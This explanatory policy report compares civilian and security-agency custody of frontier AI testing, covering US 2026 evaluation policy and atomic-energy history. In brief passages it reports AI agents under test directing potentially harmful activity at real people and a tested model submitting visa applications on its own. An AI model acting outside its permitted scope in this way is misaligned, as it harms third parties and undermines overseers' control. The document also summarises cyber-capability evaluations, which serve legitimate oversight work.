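# Should a civilian or a security agency test frontier AI? Lessons from atomic energy and encryption

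## What does a government decide when it chooses who tests frontier AI?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. A few private companies build such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, some governments have tested them, often before release, for abilities that could endanger the public, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. A government can give this work to a civilian agency, which is a body outside the military and the intelligence services, such as a standards institute or an energy commission. It can also give the work to a security agency, which is a military, intelligence or signals body whose main duty is national defence or espionage.

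The United States argued for much of 2026 over who should test frontier AI, after a presidential order gave the National Security Agency (NSA) final authority to decide which models count as dangerously capable at hacking. Until then, a small centre in the Commerce Department had led the government's testing. American governments had faced a similar choice twice before, over atomic energy in the 1940s and over encryption from the 1970s on. In each case, the government assigns custody. For AI, custody means responsibility for evaluation, which includes setting the tests, holding access to the model, running the tests, judging the results and deciding who sees them.

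### What an evaluation consists of

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Some evaluations test hacking ability, such as finding zero-days, which are flaws that a program's developers have not noticed. Most large programs contain them, and Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, had found thousands, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

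*Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days*, an article from Help Net Security, describes a simple method. Researchers put a copy of a program in an isolated container, asked the model to look for a security flaw, and left it to work alone. The model read the source code, guessed where it might fail, ran the program to check, and wrote a report with a proof-of-concept, a demonstration that the flaw is real. Someone has to confirm the report, because there is no answer key for a flaw that nobody knew about. The tester also learns a way into software that nobody has yet repaired, which is valuable knowledge. The tester can give it to the software's maker so the flaw can be fixed, but an espionage service might want to use it for spying.

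Finding a software flaw and exploiting it are different skills. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that a proof-of-concept shows only that someone can reach a flaw, not that they can do harm with it. These Anthropic researchers ran the company's models on ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. The test supplies 41 known and since repaired flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and asks for a working attack on each. A program checks for 16 separate abilities along the way and reruns the more advanced attacks with the computer's memory rearranged, so that a memorised address will not work. Mythos Preview ran code of its own choosing on 21 of the 41 flaws, while no other model did so on any of them with the same set-up.

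The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether a model can combine such skills into a full attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes an attack on a simulated company network that requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. But the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended system. Someone still has to decide whether taking over an undefended network in 3 of 10 attempts makes a model too dangerous to release.

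Hacking ability is dual-use, meaning that it has both ordinary civilian uses and military or criminal ones, so a high score is not simply bad news. Anthropic's researchers found that the improvements that made their model better at exploiting flaws also made it better at repairing them. A high score therefore interests both a finance ministry that wants the banks' software fixed and an intelligence service that wants to read a foreign government's mail.

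### Civilian and security agencies

Four bodies matter most in what follows. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US measurement and standards agency, and is part of the Commerce Department. It was called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988. NIST writes technical standards and guidelines, which private companies are mostly free to ignore.

NIST's AI testing centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, in autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

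The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects US government systems. Its director also commands the military's Cyber Command, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for technical experts who want to enter government.

UK AISI is a research organisation inside a civilian science ministry that tests leading AI models before release. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. Its interim director used to be chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

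The two types of agency differ, broadly, in five ways:

| | Civilian agency | Security agency |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Public safety, science, commerce | National defence or espionage |
| Secrecy | Open by default, with exceptions for trade secrets and some classified work | Classified by default |
| Staff | Scientists and engineers, many without security clearance | Cleared specialists, some of whom attack foreign systems for a living |
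| Oversight | Mostly public hearings, audits and records requests | Mostly closed committees and internal inspectors |
| Legal powers | Guidance; in some agencies, licensing or trade controls | Interception abroad; rules for the government's own secret networks |

In practice, the work of civilian and security agencies overlaps. CAISI's agreements of May 2026 provide for tests in classified settings, although the mission statement in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the centre the lead only in unclassified ones. NSA has an AI Security Center that works with private companies.

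An agency's civilian or security label is also a poor guide to its competence. Horizon credits NSA with one of the government's deepest pools of technical talent in computer security. CAISI, by contrast, has $10 million a year, which the Associated Press reported is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). The British body is also civilian, so some of CAISI's weakness probably comes from its funding rather than its civilian status.

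### The six functions of custody

Custody of testing involves five jobs: setting the tests and thresholds, holding access to the model, running the tests, judging the result, and deciding who learns the result. Acting on the result is a sixth job. A government can give each job to a different body, and in 2026 the United States moved substantially toward doing so.

Whoever sets the tests decides what counts as dangerous. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cyber-defence agency jointly set the tests for hacking ability, and classifies the benchmark they build. CAISI works more openly. NIST is taking public comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft guide to measuring uplift, the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task. Openness lets outsiders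 catch mistakes in a test, but it can also let developers tune their models to pass.

The developer owns the model and in most cases provides access voluntarily. According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards. They do so because testing a model that refuses every dangerous request shows little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. Such a copy would be valuable to a thief or a foreign spy, so whoever holds it needs strong security. The developer also needs some assurance that the holder will use it only for testing.

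Testing takes specialists and a great deal of computing power, and it carries risks. In July 2026, agents that UK AISI was testing with open internet access and some safety filters off directed potentially harmful activity at real people and organisations. The agency in charge does not have to provide all the staff. Evaluators from elsewhere in the US government can take part in CAISI's tests, and a taskforce of specialists from several agencies advises CAISI.

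Judging means turning scores into a verdict. Under the order, NSA's director decides whether a model passes the classified threshold, after consulting other officials. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objected that the director helps set the standard and also judges models against it, and that no outsider has the standing to catch an error. It proposed placing federally funded research centres between the developers and the deciding agencies as independent assessors, without changing who makes the final decision.

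The fifth job is deciding who learns the result. The order provides for sharing assessments with developers "as appropriate", which Breaking Defense (2026) took to mean that a company might not hear how the government rated its model. Even an agency that wants to publish may lack the authority. Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the order took effect, according to a Wall Street Journal account that Gizmodo summarised in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

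Someone then has to decide whether to act. A developer may voluntarily fix the problem or delay the release; a government may warn hospitals and banks, or try to restrict the model. The order expressly creates no licensing power. Yet in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on selling sensitive technology abroad, to restrict foreign access to a particular frontier model, as Horizon recounts. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) counted 18 days that month when two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide because of government action. The Commerce bureau that administers export controls has no assigned part in the order's testing scheme.

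The question "which agency?" can therefore have six answers, but the answers affect one another. Nobody can run a test without access, and a judge who sees only a summary score relies on whoever wrote the summary. Secrecy spreads especially easily. If the threshold is classified, the people who apply it need security clearances and nobody can publish the full reasons for a verdict, even if a civilian agency does most of the work.

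### Capture and trust

An agency is captured when its judgement shifts toward the interests of those it oversees, of another part of government, or of its own second mission. Industry can capture a tester without bribing anyone. Where access is voluntary, a developer may withhold its next model from an agency that has embarrassed it. The agency's staff may also hope to work in the industry later.

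Political superiors can capture a testing agency through appointments, budgets and control over publication. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared both that politics would influence the centre's decisions and that its findings would be toned down to protect technology companies. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money.

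The remaining kind comes from inside the agency. An agency has a dual mission when it has two duties that can conflict, such as promoting and regulating an industry, or breaking and protecting codes. NSA is the obvious example, because its defenders may want to repair a flaw that its interceptors would like to keep. CAISI has a milder conflict, since NIST charges it with evaluating American models for security risks, and also with resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and helping to secure US dominance of international standards. A dual mission gives an agency a constant reason to slant its judgement, and gives outsiders reason to suspect that it has, although it does not prove capture.

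Suspicion matters because a tester needs the trust of developers, the public and other governments. Developers will hand over less if they doubt that the tester will guard their models and trade secrets. The public has to take the tester's verdict on trust because it usually cannot check it. Other governments also need to trust the verdict if they are to rely on it instead of repeating the work. UK AISI, for example, agreed in May 2026 to share research findings with its Australian counterpart. A policy that reassures one group can alarm another, as when a company welcomes strict confidentiality that leaves the public with nothing to read.

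### Why atomic energy and encryption?

AI is often compared to nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use the comparison to discuss how to govern AI. These works usually cite the same similarities: both technologies are dual-use, came out of scientific breakthroughs, have great strategic importance and could do harm on a very large scale. Encryption, the scrambling of messages so that only the intended reader can recover them, appears less often. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, includes it as a cautionary tale because the government, and especially NSA, lost a good deal of trust when official and private interests conflicted.

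The two cases are more specifically useful for choosing an agency. In atomic energy, the United States put a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), in charge of a technology that the military badly wanted. In encryption, a civilian standards agency set the public standards while the NSA had most of the expertise.

The first big difference between atomic energy and AI is ownership. In the AEC's early years the state owned the bomb, the fissile material and the plants that made it, so the commission was inspecting government property. Private firms own the frontier models, so a tester without legal powers has to ask them for access. Uranium is also a physical material that inspectors can weigh and guard, whereas a model is a file that a thief can copy without removing the original. Vermeer finds that governments have had far more trouble controlling nonphysical assets than physical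 ones.

Encryption is closer to AI in that respect, but outsiders can check a cipher more easily than a closed model. Once a cipher's design is public, any mathematician can attack it and announce the result. A closed model runs on its owner's computers behind its owner's filters, so outsiders can check it only if the owner gives them access. (Some developers do publish their models for anyone to download. CAISI has assessed one of these, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and a sceptic could repeat that work.) Outsiders are therefore much more likely to expose a mistaken or dishonest official verdict on a cipher than a secret one on a closed model, so the encryption record may understate how much depends on the tester's honesty.

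Two histories are a small sample, and we cannot know what would have happened if the army had been in charge in the 1940s. Several of the scholars whom Hatz reviews raise this objection to their own method, but she argues that a precedent can still help identify what is likely to fail, even when the technologies are quite different. Lessons about how institutions behave, such as what an agency does with a second mission or a secret it would rather keep, apply to AI more readily than lessons about uranium. The encryption case even involves the same institutions. NIST, first under an earlier name, and NSA spent decades disputing who should judge the security of civilian technology before either had a frontier model to test.

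## Who tests frontier AI now, and what changed in 2026?

At the start of May 2026, NIST's testing centre was the main US government body that developers could ask to test an unreleased model. By December, the NSA's director had the final say on which models count as dangerously capable at hacking, and the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the country's spy agencies, chaired the president's AI task force. The centre still tested models, but it had a smaller role and a new name.

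### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The US AI Safety Institute grew out of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and began work inside NIST in 2024. That year it agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. Both companies did agree to supply models with few or no guardrails, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *US to evaluate upcoming models*.

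President Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, but kept the institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn it into CAISI, which would stay inside NIST and be industry's main government contact for testing (NIST, 2025). Lutnick had explained the idea at an awards ceremony in May, saying that companies would want somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?" and that the government would help them without regulating them (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

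Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* points out that the renamed centre went on testing. Many had expected it to give up safety work and concentrate on speeding up American AI. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation that found security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Meanwhile, Congress was expanding the military's own capacity. The annual defence bill of December 2024 provided for an AI Security Center inside NSA, according to Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024). The next year's act required the secretary of defense to set up a team to assess AI models, with standards for their performance, testing procedures and security requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes the team's job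 as writing a framework for the AI that the Pentagon develops or buys. The team had no authority over what a company could release to the public.

### The dispute of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match Lutnick's instructions and the president's AI Action Plan, so it now had agreements with five leading American developers. NIST reported that CAISI had completed at least 40 evaluations by then, including some of models that were still unreleased.

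The agreements also allowed classified tests and let evaluators from other agencies take part. The specialists who advise CAISI form the TRAINS Taskforce, which includes security agencies as well as the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research.

The taskforce has not disclosed which benchmarks it plans to use, but CAISI's public work gives some idea of how it compares models. For its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May, CAISI used nine common public benchmarks in fields such as cybersecurity, mathematics and natural science, along with a private test called PortBench. In PortBench, a model has to rewrite command-line tools in a different programming language.

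The announcement of 5 May made CAISI's position look secure, but the centre took down the announcement's web page within days. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) summarises a Washington Post account that attributes the removal to "sensitivity" in the White House.

By then the administration was arguing over a plan to give the intelligence agencies a larger role in evaluating models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had proposed an evaluation centre inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. National security aides and Commerce Department officials were on opposite sides. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku of the Post, quotes one person calling the dispute a "knife fight". The report relies on anonymous sources, and nobody has published the proposal, so it is hard to know how much of CAISI's work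 the new centre would have taken over.

Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* calls Anthropic's Mythos Preview a major catalyst for the discussions, because the model showed officials that AI could find weaknesses across computer networks, including those that run critical infrastructure. Soon afterwards, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which had similar skills. This helped the intelligence agencies' case, because if hacking is the most urgent danger from AI, the government's best hackers are an obvious choice to test for it.

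Uren agreed that the intelligence agencies have deep expertise in cybersecurity and should be involved. He objected to putting them in charge of the assessments, partly because CAISI had a head start in building the staff and equipment for testing, and partly because developers also worry that their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, which are outside NSA's field. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the intelligence agencies not to have early access to models that can be used for hacking, but thought Commerce should also have a role. Himes's argument is for early access, which an intelligence agency could have without setting the tests or deciding the results.

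At the same time, there was a second disagreement over whether the government should check models before release at all. In the first week of May, Politico reported that the White House was considering a vetting process, then that it was backing away from one. Later that month, Trump refused to sign an earlier version of the order hours before the planned ceremony, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The final order cut the government's time with a model from 90 days to 30, which the White House AI adviser David Sacks called "a game changer" because developers could take part without delaying their releases. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that Sacks had led the opposition to the longer period.

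### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 gave the leading role to the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. It did not create the intelligence centre that Cairncross had proposed, and its section on testing does not mention the Director of National Intelligence.

Section 3 gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the testing scheme. Their first task was to design a classified process for benchmarking the hacking ability of AI models. The Treasury, NSA and the civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) share this work and must consult several others, including the White House chief of staff, the president's science and technology adviser, and the secretary of commerce, who takes part through the director of NIST. CAISI, which has the most experience of testing unreleased models for the government, is not named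 and contributes only as part of NIST.

The next task was to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order first gives this task to the same group of agencies, then says the director of NSA shall make "such a determination". It does not make entirely clear whether this means setting the threshold or deciding whether a particular model has passed it. Most accounts, including Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, take it to mean the decision about a particular model. On either reading, the director has to consult the national cyber director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and other defence officials. Commerce is not on this list, so its agency NIST has a right to be heard when the test is designed but not when NSA applies it.

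The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. It lets developers ask whether a model still under development would qualify as covered. Developers can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, on agreed terms about confidentiality, security and intellectual property. They can help the government choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive the model early to strengthen their defences.

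Under the framework, the government's 30 days would come before these partners get the model, and they may get it well before the public does. Anthropic, for example, shared Mythos Preview with about 150 organisations involved in cyber defence while withholding it from everyone else.

The order bars mandatory licensing and preclearance, so a developer can release a covered model the day after NSA designates it. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out that a company can decline to take part in the programme but cannot refuse the designation.

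The scheme assigns the six functions of custody quite differently from CAISI's agreements:

| Function | Executive Order 14409 (hacking ability only) | CAISI's voluntary agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the tests | Treasury, NSA and CISA; Commerce consulted through NIST | CAISI, with advice from the TRAINS Taskforce |
| Holding access | "The Federal Government", for up to 30 days; no agency named | CAISI, often with reduced safeguards |
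| Running the tests | No agency named | CAISI, with evaluators from other agencies |
| Judging the result | NSA's director, after consultation | CAISI |
| Deciding who learns it | Shared with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | Shared with the developer and within government; public reports at officials' discretion |
| Acting on it | Developer and government choose early users; no licensing | Developer makes voluntary improvements |

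The middle column has two blanks because the order does not settle which agency keeps a copy of the model or whose staff test it. The Congressional Research Service told Congress that the order left unclear which organisations should do technical work such as building the benchmark, and with what resources. The order would permit either NSA to do the testing itself or CAISI's staff to run a benchmark and pass the scores to NSA's director.

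A separate section of the order required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse within 30 days, where government and industry would confirm the software flaws that these models find and coordinate repairs. The order provided no new money, and the Treasury had not requested any specifically for this purpose in its 2027 budget.

NSA's authority under the order covers only hacking capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not be a covered frontier model. Testing for biological and chemical dangers remains part of the civilian centre's mission, at least when the tests are unclassified.

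Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. It called for "deep, proactive" relationships with the developers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*). It also directed NSA's AI Security Center, together with the Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence, to help companies protect their data centres and models. Within the same week, NSA thus became responsible for evaluating the companies' models and advising on their security, while also being a customer for them.

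### The halt to CAISI's reports

News of the pause in CAISI's public reports came out on 9 June, a week after the order. In a letter on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He praised NSA's expertise and asked for the two agencies to work together. He argued that published findings help outside researchers improve their own tests and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

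Publication resumed within weeks, at least for Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared on 17 July, nine days after CAISI finished the work. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run) at its release. The model's safeguards allowed it to help develop working attacks on software, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models tested for comparison. Later in the summer, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, CAISI released work on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, and evaluated another Chinese model, Kimi K3, jointly with UK AISI.

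It is unclear how much the public lost through the pause. CAISI's reports before June were also mostly about Chinese models, and its agreements with American developers had never promised publication. The pause may have mattered more inside the government, as a sign of who could overrule the centre, than to readers of the centre's reports.

Commerce was losing influence over model testing, but it could still restrict exports. On 12 June, Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (the version meant for the public), and to stop foreign nationals from using them. The administration feared that Chinese or Russian intelligence services could use the models for cyberattacks, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). Anthropic then disabled access to both. The Brennan Center (2026),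 a law and policy institute, called the ban "chaotic".

Commerce imposed the restrictions ten days after an order that forbade mandatory licensing, and seven weeks before the order's testing scheme was due. It could act under export law without relying on the order or the scheme. Even parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 before the administration lifted the restrictions.

### The unpublished framework

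In early August, the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Observers had expected to read the framework because the order had classified the benchmark but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). By then, members of Congress were complaining of an "ad-hoc" AI strategy (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*).

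The one provision that became known is the exclusion of open-weight models, which the White House told major developers about. The programme therefore covers only models that a company keeps on its own computers.

CAISI rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about four months earlier. If the gap stays that small, an ability that makes a closed American model "covered" could appear a few months later in a freely downloadable model that the programme excludes. That model would also be harder to control, because people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards. Z.ai did voluntarily hold back the files for GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August while selected security partners evaluated it.

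Meanwhile, NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference on 27 August, "We want access to all the models." Defense One cautioned that "access" could mean several things. NSA might use a model through the company's own service, run a copy on government computers, or receive one for security testing. Kosiba did not say which companies were involved, or whether any had supplied an unreleased model. His remarks are good evidence of what the agency wants, but they do not show that the testing programme had begun.

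The NSA's use of the models for its own work is better documented. The New York Times reported in August that the agency had been trying out versions of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. It did so under special arrangements with Anthropic, when the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk for refusing to relax its limits on some military uses.

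### The Super Intelligence Force and the auditors

In late September, Trump hosted the heads of several AI companies at the White House, where they signed a voluntary accord on how they would police themselves. On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after "super intelligence", the term he had begun to use for AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. The other members named that day were Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. None of the four is from the Commerce Department. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

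So the office that had failed to get an evaluation centre in May was leading AI policy by October. However, the task force is not a testing body. Its first action came after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate delays in reporting such events.

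At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the group adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, or until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned the president's council of science advisers to study the risks. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the study will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Biological risks, which the June order left out, are therefore back under consideration.

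The members have divided some of the work. Michael is to build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) adds that the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. Under Michael's system, a defence official would receive reports of problems that arise after a model is tested, even if a civilian agency had done the tests.

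On 3 December, the task force met six signatories of the accord: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor the safety of its models. Each also agreed to announce by then a plan for technical controls to keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post). Minimum internal standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date.

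These promises would add a new kind of tester to the American system, a private auditor that the developer chooses and pays. The auditors would examine whether a company can keep its own models under control, whereas NSA's testing under the June order concerns what a model could do for an attacker. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor.

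Almost all of this rests on presidential orders and voluntary agreements, which a president can undo alone, as Trump did with Biden's order less than 15 months after it was signed. Several bills in Congress could make parts of it more permanent. A draft from the House Science Committee (2026) would write CAISI's duties into law. A bipartisan Senate bill introduced in October would have the secretary of defense create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Congress usually passes such measures as part of the annual defence bill. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version for 2027 and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers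 still had to agree on a final text.

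## Did civilian control of atomic energy work?

After nearly a year of public argument, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which transferred the nuclear programme from the army to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC ran the programme from January 1947 to January 1975. At first it kept the country's atomic bombs out of military hands, but by 1961 the armed forces held about nine-tenths of them. By then the AEC was also regulating an industry it was trying to create, and it handled the conflict between those roles so badly that Congress abolished it.

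### The army's bill and McMahon's

The army built the bomb through the Manhattan Project, led by General Leslie Groves. In the last weeks of the war, military lawyers drafted a peacetime atomic energy law with help from Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had organised much of the country's wartime science. Groves expected Congress to accept it more or less as written, according to *Liminal 1946* (2013). The resulting May-Johnson bill, named after its House and Senate sponsors, proposed a part-time governing board with a full-time administrator and deputy. The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) says that serving officers could have filled any of these posts.

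The project's scientists disagreed about the bill. Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer accepted it with some misgivings, but many of their colleagues in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not. They had put up with military control of research during the war and now wanted to exchange results freely again. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says they particularly disliked the penalties for breaking security rules, which were ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. Time's *The Guilty Men* reported that some scientists talked of violating the army's rules to force a showdown.

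Other opponents of military control had broader reasons. In *A Law Is Passed*, Byron Miller (1948) recalled that many people saw "a simple choice between war and peace", while a few doubted that armed forces trained in obedience would respond to the public will. Miller had helped draft the rival bill, so this is an advocate's account. The military responded by pointing to the spectacular success of the Manhattan Project. In 2026, NSA's supporters similarly pointed to the agency's skill at hacking.

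How military the bill was is also debatable. It allowed officers to run the commission but did not require it, and Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, considers the label "not entirely true". But the label persisted. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, attributes the bill's rejection to the argument that it gave the military too much power over the future of nuclear technology. It cites the official history by Hewlett and Anderson (1962), *The New World, 1939-1946*.

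President Truman withdrew his support as opposition grew in late 1945. Brien McMahon, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, had become chair of a new Senate committee on atomic energy, and on 20 December he introduced a bill for a fully civilian commission. Groves objected that the bill's security rules were weak and that it gave the military too little representation. He also opposed making the commissioners full-time, because he thought more eminent people would serve part-time, and he wanted the military to keep the bombs, according to Atomic Archive.

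News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946 and strengthened the military's case. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican from Michigan, proposed a compromise that would give the armed forces a formal channel into the commission but no seats on it. He said there should not be "a single closed door" to the military's representatives or to Congress. The Senate passed the amended bill on 1 June. The House then voted to add a military member to the commission, but Time reported that Vandenberg and the other senators refused, and the House gave way. Truman signed the Act on 1 August.

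### What the Act gave each side

US Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) put atomic energy under a commission of five full-time members, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The commission owned all fissionable material in the country, meaning the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. It could let private companies hold some for research, but they could not own it. The commission also owned every plant that could make enough fissionable material for a bomb, and took over the Manhattan Project's weapons, laboratories and patents.

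Even so, the commission could build bombs only with the president's express consent, which it had to obtain at least once a year. The president could also order it at any time to deliver weapons to the armed forces.

The military kept a good deal of influence over atomic energy. The head of the commission's weapons division had to be a member of the armed forces. Vandenberg's amendment created the Military Liaison Committee, whose members the war and navy departments chose. The commission had to consult this committee and keep it fully informed on anything the committee itself considered relevant to military uses. If the committee disliked a decision, it could complain to the secretaries of war and the navy, either of whom could take the matter to the president. The 2026 order on AI gives NIST no comparable right of appeal.

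The Act also declared that civilian uses of atomic energy would always come second to "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security". A commissioner who put peaceful research ahead of weapons would therefore have gone against the law.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had a stricter secrecy rule than the May-Johnson bill, which had alarmed the scientists. "Restricted data" covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, unless the commission decided that publication was safe. Information in those fields was secret from the moment someone thought of it, even if that person had never worked for the government. No official had to decide to classify it, as most secrecy rules require. Lawyers later called such information "born secret". Disclosing it with intent to injure the United States could carry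 the death penalty if a jury recommended it, while the maximum sentence under May-Johnson had been ten years.

The rule also bound the AEC. Except in emergencies, it could not hire anyone until the Federal Bureau of Investigation had reported on the person's character, associations and loyalty. It could not share information on industrial uses with other countries until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards existed. The Act told the commission to encourage the free exchange of scientific ideas, but it left each release to officials who could get into trouble for releasing too much. Civilian control therefore did not bring the openness that many of its supporters had expected.

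Some of those supporters soon lost patience. In 1948 Louis Ridenour, a scientist who had campaigned for McMahon's bill, complained to the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, about the commission's reluctance to displease "ultraconservative" members of Congress or the armed forces. Hewlett and Duncan quote his letter in *Atomic Shield*, the second volume of the official history.

### Who should hold the bombs?

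The Act gave the AEC custody of the bombs, meaning physical and legal possession, unless the president ordered otherwise. The armed forces soon asked for custody themselves. In April 1947 Lilienthal told Truman that the country had only about 13 bombs, none of them assembled, and no team qualified to assemble them.

The Military Liaison Committee argued in November 1947 that the forces needed to possess the bombs to be ready to use them. Lilienthal replied that the forces had no experience of handling, storing or maintaining the weapons. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought the weapons were too complicated for them. Both objections were reasonable, but soldiers could hardly gain the experience while civilians kept the weapons. Wellerstein points out that even the empty bomb casings counted as restricted data, so soldiers needed a full FBI investigation before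 they could look at one.

In May 1948 the two sides met in New Mexico to compare their arguments. Donald Carpenter, a businessman who now chaired the liaison committee, concluded that soldiers could do everything custody required except examine the weapons for ways to improve the design. He proposed that the military take the bombs and give AEC scientists access for this work, but Lilienthal refused.

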